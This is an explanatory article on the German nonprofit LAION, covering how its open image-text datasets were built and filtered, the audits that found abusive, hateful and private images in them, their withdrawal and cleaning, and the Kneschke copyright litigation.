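# LAION, its open datasets, its campaign for open AI and the disputes over them

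## How LAION began and built its image datasets

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German nonprofit that publishes free datasets, models and software for machine learning. Volunteers started it in 2021. It is known mostly for two collections of image-text pairs, which are images paired with text that describes them. LAION-400M was released in August 2021 with 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B in March 2022 with 5.85 billion. A model can learn from enough of these pairs to match words to pictures or to draw pictures from words. Both collections are link-only datasets, meaning that they contain web addresses and captions, and users must download the images themselves.

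Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on these links. Critics inspected the data, which was open to anyone. In 2023 researchers reported finding links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over copyright, and as of December 2026 his case is before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. LAION campaigns for governments to fund open AI.

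### A chat server and a registered association

Christoph Schuhmann, a Hamburg schoolteacher of physics and computer science, was spending time on a Discord server (an online chat group) for AI enthusiasts when OpenAI presented two models in January 2021. DALL-E drew pictures from written descriptions, and CLIP scored how well a text matched an image. CLIP could also sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without training on that test. It got 76.2 percent right, while the best earlier attempt had reached 11.5 percent, according to *LAION-5B* (2022) by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues.

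*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the new dataset of 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI's researchers assembled for CLIP. OpenAI released CLIP models but not the dataset. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) wrote that the largest open collections of the time had around 10 million pairs, enough to train interesting models but too few for the best results.

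Schuhmann feared that one, two or three companies would end up controlling the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's profile *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023). Within a few weeks, he and other members of the server had 3 million image-text pairs, and after three months they released 400 million. Many people lent their computers for the work. In his announcement, Schuhmann thanked, among others, friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with".

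LAION's *Team* page lists five founders. Schuhmann leads the organisation. Jenia Jitsev, who heads a machine-learning lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany, leads the science, and Richard Vencu leads the engineering. Romain Beaumont built much of the software. Robert Kaczmarczyk, whose background is in epidemiology, looks after community and operations. Theo Coombes, Aarush Katta and Mehdi Cherti also count as founding members. Cherti works at Jülich too, and according to Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), he and Jitsev joined because companies such as Google and OpenAI were developing the new models behind closed doors.

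LAION's legal body is LAION e.V. in Hamburg, according to its privacy policy. The letters stand for *eingetragener Verein* (registered association), a members' organization that a local court enters in a public register. Registration lets the association own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. It has no shareholders, though critics have charged that its nonprofit form shielded companies that profited from the data.

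LAION had little money at first. The donors to LAION-400M were doodlebot.ai, The Eye (a web archive) and Gentec Data, a company with which Vencu was affiliated. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, made a one-off donation in 2021. Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, joined the chat and offered to pay for computing with no conditions. The volunteers thought he was a crank. Schuhmann said in the Gulf News profile that about four weeks later they had cloud processors that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. He put LAION's budget at "maybe" $10,000 from donors. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, launched Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION's data, in 2022 and hired two of LAION's researchers. By April 2023 the company was seeking a valuation of $4 billion, while Schuhmann kept his teaching job and took no profit.

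In *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the dataset, Beaumont (2022) thanks Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability AI for computing resources but gives no sums. The German state made a larger contribution in kind through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which granted time on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer at Jülich. LAION trained models there to test whether its data worked. One of those models occupied 400 high-end processors for 88 hours, or about 35,000 processor-hours. Even at a dollar per processor-hour, training it would have cost more than three times the $10,000 Schuhmann mentioned, so using the links was more expensive than collecting them.

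### From web page to dataset

LAION took its raw material from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that copies much of the public web and gives the copies away. Common Crawl releases a snapshot about once a month, each covering some 3 billion pages. It also supplies smaller files that list only the links and image tags of every page, and LAION read these instead of the full text. An image tag gives the address of an image and often an "alt text", a short description that screen-reading software can read aloud to blind visitors. LAION's program took every tag with an alt text and used that text as the caption. A language detector then sorted the captions into English, other languages, and unclear.

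The team then downloaded the images, because nobody can judge whether a caption fits without seeing the picture. About 300 cheap cloud machines worked in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, roughly 290 to 430 million links a day, the 50 billion candidates would have taken four to six months, which fits the period of September 2021 to January 2022 that Schuhmann and colleagues give. Some websites' defences had raised abuse alerts during the collection of LAION-400M, so the team shuffled the order of the links and kept a shared record of addresses already visited to avoid sending any site the same request repeatedly.

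The software removed captions of fewer than five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, oversized images and duplicates. The rest went to CLIP, which did most of the filtering.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. During training OpenAI adjusted the two networks until the arrows of an image and its own caption pointed in similar directions and the arrows of mismatched pairs pointed apart. The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between its arrows. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

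cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result lies between −1 and 1.

For LAION-5B, the team removed every English pair that scored below 0.28. For all other pairs, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. LAION-400M had a higher threshold of 0.3, which Schuhmann and the other volunteers chose by trying several values and checking how well the texts fitted the images. They had found 0.28 or 0.29 acceptable in many cases, so the team lowered the threshold for LAION-5B.

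A real entry from the English part of LAION-5B has the caption "Blue Beach Umbrellas, Point Of Rocks, Crescent Beach, Siesta Key - Spiral Notebook". Since it is in the dataset, its image and caption had a cosine similarity of at least 0.28. The CLIP model uses lists of 512 numbers, but three invented numbers can show the arithmetic. Let the image be u = (0.60, 0.80, 0) and the caption v = (0.50, 0, 0.87). Both have a length of almost exactly 1, so the cosine is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the pair stays. If another shop showed the same picture with the alt text "Free shipping on all orders", and CLIP placed that text at w = (0.20, 0, 0.98), the cosine would be 0.12 and the pair would be removed. The caption that passes still reads more like a shop listing than a careful description, as do a great many of LAION's captions.

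This step removed around 90 percent of the 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English captions and 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages. The most common languages in this second group are Russian (10.6 percent), French (7.4), German and Spanish (6.6 each) and Chinese (6.3). The remaining 1.27 billion pairs have captions in no clear language, many of them names of products or places.

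*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of CLIP filtering, also treats the CLIP score as the main filter. LAION wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's hidden dataset, yet it used a model trained on that dataset to select its own image-text pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that this introduces a bias that is hard to assess. They also note that a high score does not guarantee a good caption. Critics of LAION-400M had shown cases where CLIP scored a malicious description above a harmless one. But checking billions of pairs by hand was never an option, and CLIP was the tool available to volunteers in early 2021.

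LAION deleted the images after scoring them, according to its *Questions, answered* page, and published the links, captions and scores. It did not always delete them immediately. In August 2021 Schuhmann listed a 10-terabyte version of LAION-400M with shrunken images, for internal use, and told outsiders to download the images themselves because of licensing.

### Tags, search tools and dead links

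LAION labelled sexual images automatically and left most of them in. For LAION-400M, it again used CLIP, this time to compare each image with a list of category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". It tagged an image-caption pair "NSFW" (not safe for work) if the two best matches were both sexual categories, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. To try to keep out illegal material, it deleted pairs tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if the caption or image seemed to involve children.

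Schuhmann reported a hand check of 3,456 pairs. The tags flagged 77 as NSFW, 4 of them correctly, and missed 8 of the 12 images that a person judged to be NSFW. Schuhmann thought the overall rate of such images, under 1 percent, was too low to be a problem, but at the rate in his sample, the full dataset would contain about 1.4 million of them.

For LAION-5B, the team trained a classifier to estimate the probability that each image is unsafe. Beaumont reports that it was 96.1 percent accurate on a balanced test of 3,000 images and that about 3 percent of the dataset is unsafe. A second model estimates whether an image has a watermark, the stamp that picture agencies print across their previews. Generators trained on watermarked pictures tend to draw watermarks. The watermark model, trained on 90,000 examples, flagged about 6 percent of the English images, but this figure is uncertain because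 the testers could not agree on what counts as a watermark.

The team kept the tags advisory so that other researchers could study offensive material and build better filters. It also told users never to use the dataset as released for models in production. The tags therefore worked as a safeguard only if the people who downloaded the links used them. LAION withdrew both datasets in December 2023, after outsiders found illegal images that the filters had missed.

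Two free programs made the link lists usable. The first, img2dataset, downloads and resizes the images. One ordinary machine with a fast connection can process 100 million in 20 hours, and ten machines could download all of LAION-5B in a week. The second, clip-retrieval, indexes CLIP embeddings and finds those nearest to any phrase or picture. LAION ran it as a public website where a photographer or a patient could search for their own pictures, which no company allowed with its private training data.

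LAION distributes links rather than the images themselves, which limits how closely anyone can repeat an experiment. Pages vanish and owners replace images, so two teams that download LAION-5B a year apart train on different data, and the later team cannot recover what the earlier one had. Schuhmann and colleagues did not guarantee that the images would remain available or provide an archive, citing the dataset's size. The losses are unlikely to be random, since shop listings and news photographs presumably disappear faster than museum pages. LAION also published embeddings of the images, so researchers can still analyse some properties of those that have disappeared.

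LAION-5B's use of links benefits the people in the pictures, because if a website deletes an image, later users can no longer fetch it from that address. The deletion does not remove copies that earlier users made.

### Models trained on LAION's links

As a first test, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, used a single consumer graphics card to train an open imitation of DALL-E on about 7.2 million of the pairs. It produced recognisable pictures. Stable Diffusion followed in 2022 on a much larger scale. Its training began with 237,000 steps on the English pairs of LAION-5B at 256 by 256 pixels, then continued for 194,000 steps at 512 by 512 on a high-resolution subset. The last 905,000 steps, about two thirds of the total, used a version of LAION-Aesthetics, which LAION's *News & releases* page describes as a group of subsets with high visual quality. To make it, LAION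 trained small models on top of CLIP to predict how attractive people would find a picture, and kept the pictures with high scores. Much of the polish of Stable Diffusion's output probably comes from that selection.

Google also used LAION's data for its image generators Imagen and Parti. Google withheld Imagen from the public because of biases in the model's output, according to the Gulf News profile. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public and said it had tried to remove adult content with LAION's filter.

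OpenCLIP, free software for training models of the CLIP type, was the more lasting product for researchers. LAION and its partners used it to study how such models improve with scale, which only companies with private data had been able to do before. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) varied the size of the model (five sizes), the number of distinct image-text pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the number of pairs used in training, counting repeats (3, 13 or 34 billion). The team had the resources for only a few runs of the two largest models. Training used up to 1,520 processors at once and took place at Jülich and partly on Stability AI's machines.

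They found that error falls with computation as a power law, E = βC^α, where E is the error, C the total computation, β a constant and α a negative exponent. With α = −0.11, ten times the computation cuts the error by 22 percent, since 10^−0.11 is about 0.78. They fitted the same curve to OpenAI's own CLIP models and got different values of α.

| Test | α, LAION data | Cut in error per tenfold computation | α, OpenAI data | Cut in error per tenfold computation |
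|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.11 | 22% | −0.16 | 31% |
| Classifying harder ImageNet variants | −0.13 | 26% | −0.24 | 42% |
| Finding the right image or caption, MS-COCO | −0.08 | 17% | −0.05 | 11% |
| Finding the right image or caption, Flickr30K | −0.19 | 35% | −0.10 | 21% |

Models trained on LAION's pairs thus improved more at search as they were scaled up, while those trained on OpenAI's improved more at classification. The architectures and training recipes were nearly the same, so Cherti and colleagues suspect that the data caused the difference. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts that OpenAI collected its pairs by searching for about 500,000 terms and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. That may have tilted its dataset towards categories like ImageNet's. LAION had kept pairs whose picture and text scored as a good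 match, which is close to what a search test measures.

The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. OpenAI's curves are based on three models, and nobody outside the company could train more on the same data. The LAION results are much firmer because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the experiments. They also show something smaller experiments could easily miss, that more data helps only if training lasts long enough. When the dataset for the smallest model grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, ImageNet accuracy barely changed if the model saw 13 billion pairs in training, counting repeats (62.9 against 62.6 percent), but it rose if the model saw 34 billion (64.1 against 65.5 percent).

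The largest fully trained model reached 78.0 percent on ImageNet, then the best result for a public CLIP model. *DataComp* (2023) introduced a contest in which all entrants use the same training code and compete on how they select data from 12.8 billion candidate pairs, again from Common Crawl. A smaller model trained on the organisers' own best selection, DataComp-1B, soon beat the earlier record with 79.2 percent, 3.7 points above the OpenAI model of the same design. LAION's datasets still remained the most common choice for open replications of CLIP, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*.

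## Abusive and private material in the datasets

Within weeks of LAION-400M's release in August 2021, people who tried its search page complained that harmless queries returned pornographic and violent pictures. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) followed up the complaints in *Multimodal datasets*. On 12 September they entered words for relatives, such as "aunty", and for nationalities, such as "Indian" and "Nigerian". The page returned images from pornographic websites, including images of rape.

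The search page ran on CLIP, so its results might have reflected how CLIP ranks pictures more than what the dataset contains. To check, the auditors downloaded the captions and links of all 413,871,335 pairs and searched them as plain text. "Desi", a word for South Asian people and things, matched 34,516 captions, and 34 percent of those pairs also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or link. The same was true of 28 percent of the 37,769 matches for "Latina" and 16 percent of the 16,766 matches for "nun".

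The word search flagged 25,201 pairs, of which LAION's automatic tags had marked only about 5 percent "NSFW" and 59 percent "UNLIKELY". The auditors acknowledged that their word list was crude. It included "hot" and "adult", which appear in many innocent captions, and the three search terms had already returned pornography. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the dataset as a whole, but they are good evidence that nobody should have relied on the tags alone.

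The audit also questioned the choice of CLIP as the main filter. Birhane and her colleagues gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The caption calling it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, below LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3, while one describing "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. Because the captions were invented, the test does not measure how often this happened with real ones.

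The auditors' broader argument was that a dataset is cheaper to expand than to clean. LAION's volunteers estimated that $5,000 would buy at least another billion image-text pairs, while cleaning is slow, expensive and sometimes distressing work. ImageNet had fewer than 15 million images, yet its makers took a decade to recommend dropping some 2,700 categories, and developers mostly kept using the old version. The auditors also reported that some images in LAION-400M were plainly illegal, and warned that a large model might memorise such an image and reproduce it.

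### Hateful captions and the size of a dataset

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger dataset is also a worse one. They compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Taking 100,000 from each of the files that make up the two datasets gave them 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions. A free language tool called pysentimiento, trained to detect racism and misogyny, gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted a particular group, and that it was aggressive. Their measure, the hate content rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold P:

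HCR(P) = 100 × (captions scoring above P) / (captions sampled)

With P set at 0.5 and a caption counted if any of its three scores exceeded P, the rate was 0.298 percent for LAION-400M (95 percent confidence interval 0.292 to 0.304) and 0.344 percent for LAION-2B-en (0.341 to 0.347). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's headline figure, a relative increase of about 12 percent, is cautious because it compares the top of the lower interval with the bottom of the higher one. The rates themselves differ by 15 percent, or less than 0.05 percentage points.

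LAION-2B-en's higher rate of hateful captions is weak evidence that scale itself makes data worse, since a random tenth of the dataset would have roughly the same rate as the whole. LAION had loosened its CLIP threshold between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which Birhane and her co-authors name as a possible cause. Another possible cause is that LAION drew on poorer parts of Common Crawl to reach its target. Both would be effects of how LAION collected more pairs. The number of hateful captions did grow, from an estimated 1.2 million in LAION-400M to around 8 million in LAION-2B-en.

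One can also dispute what the tool counts as hate. It gave a score of 0.9 to a caption that read like a partisan headline and claimed that Joe Biden's spending would go to "illegal immigrants". The researchers knew of no studies on how well the tool works on different varieties of English.

LAION's classifier looked only at images, so it could not detect captions about sexual violence paired with inoffensive pictures. Of the pairs it rated safe, 0.24 percent had captions that scored as hateful. Filtering the text as well would have caught more of these pairs.

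### The Stanford report

Rumours that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had circulated among developers for some time, but the law forbids ordinary researchers to search for it. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online harms, began investigating the dataset in September 2023. He said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outside party had brought suspicions to the group after failing to get anyone to act.

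The researchers used hash matching to count abuse images without viewing any themselves, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains. Hash-matching software reduces an image to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that child protection organisations have already identified. The team began with entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as probably unsafe, and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching service. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, then checked matches where possible. The team also used machine-learning tools to find further candidates, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States supplied more fingerprints.

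Thiel (2023) published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The team had found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Across the dataset's 5.85 billion pairs, that is about one suspected instance in 1.8 million and one validated instance in 5.8 million.

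Both shares are probably too low. The team examined some 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). About 30 percent of the links it checked were dead but may have worked when developers downloaded their training images. Fingerprint matching also detects only images already on a list. But multiplying the result by 180 to cover the whole dataset would be a mistake, because the team had searched the entries most likely to contain abuse. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. Even five times the suspected figure would be about one image-text pair in 360,000.

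Although the illegal images were a tiny share of the dataset, Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded all the images by late 2023 possessed thousands of illegal ones. He was less certain about their effect on image generators. He wrote that the abuse images probably had some influence, but that a model can also generate such material by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. He was particularly concerned about repeated copies of the same picture, because they reinforce the likeness of a specific victim.

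### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) said that day that it had a zero-tolerance policy for illegal content, that its datasets held only links from Common Crawl, and that it had filtered them before release. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that EU data protection law (the GDPR) required the immediate deletion of such data.

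LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of this problem on their public chat server as early as 2021, according to 404 Media. Schuhmann had told Bloomberg earlier in 2023 that he knew of no such material in LAION-5B but had not reviewed the data in great depth, The Register reported.

LAION objected to learning of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the maintainer first. The Stanford team had reported the links to child protection organisations to get the images taken down at the source, which was the more important step. Still, a private warning to LAION could have ended the distribution of the links sooner.

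The datasets were supposed to return in January 2024, but the cleaning took until 30 August, when LAION (2024) announced Re-LAION-5B. LAION worked with Thiel, the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks abuse images. The two organisations supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links. LAION could compare these with its data without opening any suspect links, because in early 2023 it had computed fingerprints for all the images in LAION-5B to stop anyone from slipping altered pictures into the dataset. It found and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008.

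LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for material LAION's partners had already listed by July 2024, so it leaves out images nobody had reported. The method also used exact fingerprints, which stop matching if someone resizes or otherwise changes a file.

The new dataset comes in two versions, and both leave out far more than the matched links. For Re-LAION-5B-research, LAION also dropped pairs that had a high unsafe score and suspicious words in the text, about 65 million in all. Re-LAION-5B-research-safe leaves out most sexual images as well, which brings the total removed to 176 million. LAION says the cleaned dataset has 5.5 billion pairs, which is smaller than these removals alone would make it. Researchers who want either version must state their affiliation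 and agree to conditions of use.

Removing so many harmless pairs was also meant to conceal which links led to abuse images. Thiel had worried that anyone could get a list of those links by comparing a cleaned version with the old one. With LAION's release, that comparison gives a list in which they are mixed with tens of millions of others. Groups that hold old copies can use the same comparison to clean them, but LAION can only urge them to do so because it has no control over their copies.

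LAION has even less control over trained models, because deleting a link does not remove what a model has already learned from the image. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was "really in the models", and estimated that thousands of them derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. His report recommended withdrawing any of these that lacked added safety measures. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from the hosting platform Hugging Face shortly before September 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then the model had been available for nearly two years, and anyone could have kept a copy.

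### Medical records and family photographs

Much of the private material in LAION-5B was legal to possess, which made it harder to get removed. In September 2022 an artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, a site for searching the dataset. The site returned two pictures of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013. She had signed a form limiting them to her medical file. The surgeon died in 2018, and she suspects someone took the files from his practice. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) confirmed her account and reported thousands of similar patient photographs.

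When a friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to remove her pictures, Romain Beaumont replied that the best way was to ask the website hosting them. LAION also had a removal form for Europeans under the GDPR. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, the form accepted requests only if the data linked the image to a name, phone number or address, and Lapine's pictures had none of these. The rule makes some sense for a dataset of links, but face-search services can now identify the person in an unlabelled photograph in seconds.

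Reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, investigated collections of AI training data in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) provided more detailed evidence about children, finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some with names in the caption or web address. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs, of children from Australia. One caption gave two small boys' full names, their ages and their preschool, which the organisation could not find anywhere else online. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in searches.

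Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 image-text pairs. It called its count a significant undercount, which must be right. But the count cannot be used to estimate a total for the whole dataset, because Human Rights Watch's announcements do not describe how it chose the pairs.

LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data exactly, and urged the children's guardians to take the pictures off the public web. The denial was too broad. Birhane and colleagues cite experiments in which models reproduced exact copies of training images that occurred many times, and nearly 30 percent of LAION-2B-en consists of duplicates. A family snapshot that appears only once is much less likely to be reproduced, but it is still possible.

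Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) put the tally at 720 children by September 2024 and confirmed that the pictures the group had reported were gone from the new dataset. LAION counted 399 links and removed them all as a precaution, though it said that only some led to private information.

### Checking before release, and responsibility upstream

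Thiel's main criticism is that LAION did not use a check that already existed. He told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had worked with a child protection organisation while collecting the images. Instead, it relied on its own classifier and a list of keywords, some of them poorly chosen. According to PetaPixel, he thought a scrape of the whole internet belonged in a research project and should not have been "open-sourced without a lot more rigorous attention".

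LAION has defended open release from the beginning. Schuhmann and colleagues called LAION-5B "uncurated" when they published it, and argued that openness would reveal dangers that might otherwise go unreported. LAION's critics largely agree that openness has this benefit. Human Rights Watch wrote that its research was possible only because the dataset was open. Thiel suspected that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted their training data open to audit too. Even the 2021 audit commended LAION for giving outsiders a view of data that large companies keep hidden.

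That is a strong case for publishing the dataset, but it does not explain why LAION published it before checking it. LAION could have fingerprinted every picture when downloading it for scoring. When it asked for lists after the scandal, the first ones arrived within about two months, though in 2021, as a group of unknown volunteers, it might have had more trouble getting them. LAION now advises everyone who builds datasets from the web to get such lists from expert organisations, which is close to what Thiel says LAION should have done.

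Outside checks are also slow and expensive. The English part of LAION-5B takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues had the resources to analyse only a sample of its captions. Four years after LAION-400M appeared, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) still described quantitative auditing of such datasets as underexplored. Earlier analyses had mostly covered a subset or just the text, while this study annotated the entire dataset.

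Smaller datasets have similar problems. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a 2025 audit that found nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. That is roughly one image in a thousand, far higher than any rate reported for LAION-5B, though NudeNet drew partly on pornographic sites. NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used it or a classifier trained on it.

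LAION was right that the problem began before the material reached its datasets. The abuse images were hosted on social networks and blogging services as well as pornographic sites, and Common Crawl passed on their addresses with the rest of the web pages it had copied. Thiel explained that many platforms scan pictures only at upload, so they miss images posted before they introduced scanning or before the image was added to a list of known abuse material. He suggested that they scan their old files too. A host can then remove an image for everyone, which a dataset maintainer cannot do.

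LAION selected the images it linked to and offered them as training material, so it had both the opportunity and a reason to check them. The companies that trained on the data could also have checked it, because it came with LAION's scores for unsafe content. Thiel faults the makers of the first Stable Diffusion models for training on sexual images and pictures of children together. Stability AI told The Register that it had used a filtered subset and had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5.

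More of the blame for the private photographs falls on others. Whoever let the surgeon's files out wronged Lapine first, and LAION's software could hardly have detected that she had not consented. But once she found the pictures, LAION could have deleted two links, and under its rules she had no way to make it do so.

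## The copyright case over LAION-5B

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found his pictures in LAION-5B in early 2023 and asked LAION to take them out. LAION's lawyers replied that the association stored only links and so had no pictures to delete. When he pressed the claim, they sent him a bill for €887, citing a rule that lets people recover their legal costs after an unjustified copyright warning. Kneschke published the exchange on his blog and sued in Hamburg in April 2023.

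The suit concerns a single photograph that Kneschke had put online through a stock picture agency. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the agency's preview of it to check the picture against its caption. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to the Federal Court of Justice's summary, available in English in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The ban was in ordinary prose and appeared in both the agency's terms of service and the site's source code, as Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes.

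Neither side disputes that LAION downloaded the file, according to *Machine readable or not?*, Wolters Kluwer's account of the first hearing. LAION's argument that it publishes only links therefore does not decide the case, because German law treats even a temporary copy as a reproduction, which requires permission or a statutory exception. LAION had no permission and argued at first that its download fell under an exception for fleeting technical copies, such as those a web browser makes. The Hamburg Regional Court disagreed, because LAION had fetched the file deliberately to analyse it. That left the two exceptions for text and data mining.

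### Sections 44b and 60d

Both exceptions come from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Germany added them to its Copyright Act in June 2021, shortly before LAION downloaded the photograph.

Section 44b, based on Article 4 of the directive, allows anyone, including companies, to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. It defines this as the automated analysis of "one or more" digital works to obtain information, in particular about patterns, trends and correlations. The copies must be deleted once they are no longer needed for the analysis. Rights holders can refuse, but for works on the internet a refusal is valid only if it is machine-readable.

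Section 60d, based on Article 3, covers scientific research. It applies to universities, institutes and other organisations that do research without commercial aims, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. An organisation loses the privilege if a company has a decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

LAION needs only one of these exceptions, so Kneschke has to defeat both. If LAION is a research organisation, the agency's ban is irrelevant. A company that downloads the same photograph can rely only on section 44b, so a valid ban would be decisive. Under the "three-step test" of EU law, both exceptions may apply only in special cases, may not impair the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unduly harm the rights holder's legitimate interests.

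### The two Hamburg rulings

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit under section 60d on 27 September 2024 (310 O 227/23). The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, also in Hamburg, rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (5 U 104/24; Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the appeal judges also relied on section 44b, which gives LAION a second defence.

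Both courts found that matching an image to its caption is text and data mining. The Regional Court saw the comparison as a search for correlations. The appeal judges reasoned that whether a picture fits its description is information, and that LAION's software obtained it by automated analysis. They considered it irrelevant whether later training of a generative model would also qualify. Lawyers had questioned whether the drafters of the 2019 directive had generative AI in mind. Filikhina (2025), in a conference talk, asked whether the EU's AI Act has made that dispute obsolete, since the Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under Article 4 of the directive, which would be odd if the article did not apply to them.

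The courts differed on the agency's ban. The Regional Court did not need to decide whether a ban in natural language is machine-readable, because section 60d was enough to settle the case, but it leaned towards Kneschke. It thought such a ban could suffice if software could understand it. The judges saw a contradiction in letting developers mine the web to build better language models while excusing them from using such models to read a refusal. Filikhina objects that this defeats the purpose of the rule, which is to make reservations quick and certain to detect.

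The appeal court asked whether software could have recognised the ban in the second half of 2021, and it put the burden of proof on Kneschke, who had not shown that it could. That seems fair to LAION, which worked from Common Crawl's files and would have needed a separate system to find and interpret every website's terms. But the reasoning gets weaker each year. Language models can now read a page of terms for a fraction of a cent, so somebody who scraped the same agency in 2026 could hardly count on the same result.

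LAION's status as a research organisation matters most, because section 60d would protect it even if a ban on using the images were fully machine-readable. The Regional Court accepted that a dataset is not yet new knowledge, but held that research includes the groundwork for later findings. The appeal judges called LAION's work a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge, and counted it as applied research. Companies' use of the data did not change this, since an open-source approach makes results available to everyone, including commercial providers. HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes the resulting exception as broad and unrestricted.

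LAION's own scaling study of CLIP models supports the finding. But if preparing data for other people's research is enough to qualify for the privilege, many groups that give away datasets could claim it, including some that never conduct studies of their own.

### The hearing at the Federal Court of Justice

The appeal court allowed Kneschke to take the case further, and the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe heard it on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). According to the AFP report *Datensatz für KI-Training* in Unternehmen-Heute, presiding judge Thomas Koch said the case was only about creating the dataset, not how it was used later. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction and that the open question was whether an exception justified it.

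Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not done any data mining. He said mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software had processed one picture and one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining because it produced information about whether the picture and text matched.

The wording of the law favours LAION on this point. Section 44b refers to "one or more" works, and the directive's definition covers "any automated analytical technique" for generating information from text and data, with no minimum quantity. Even if quantity did matter, LAION repeated the comparison billions of times and kept or dropped each pair based on the result. Kneschke probably has a better chance on the other two questions, where the directive gives less guidance.

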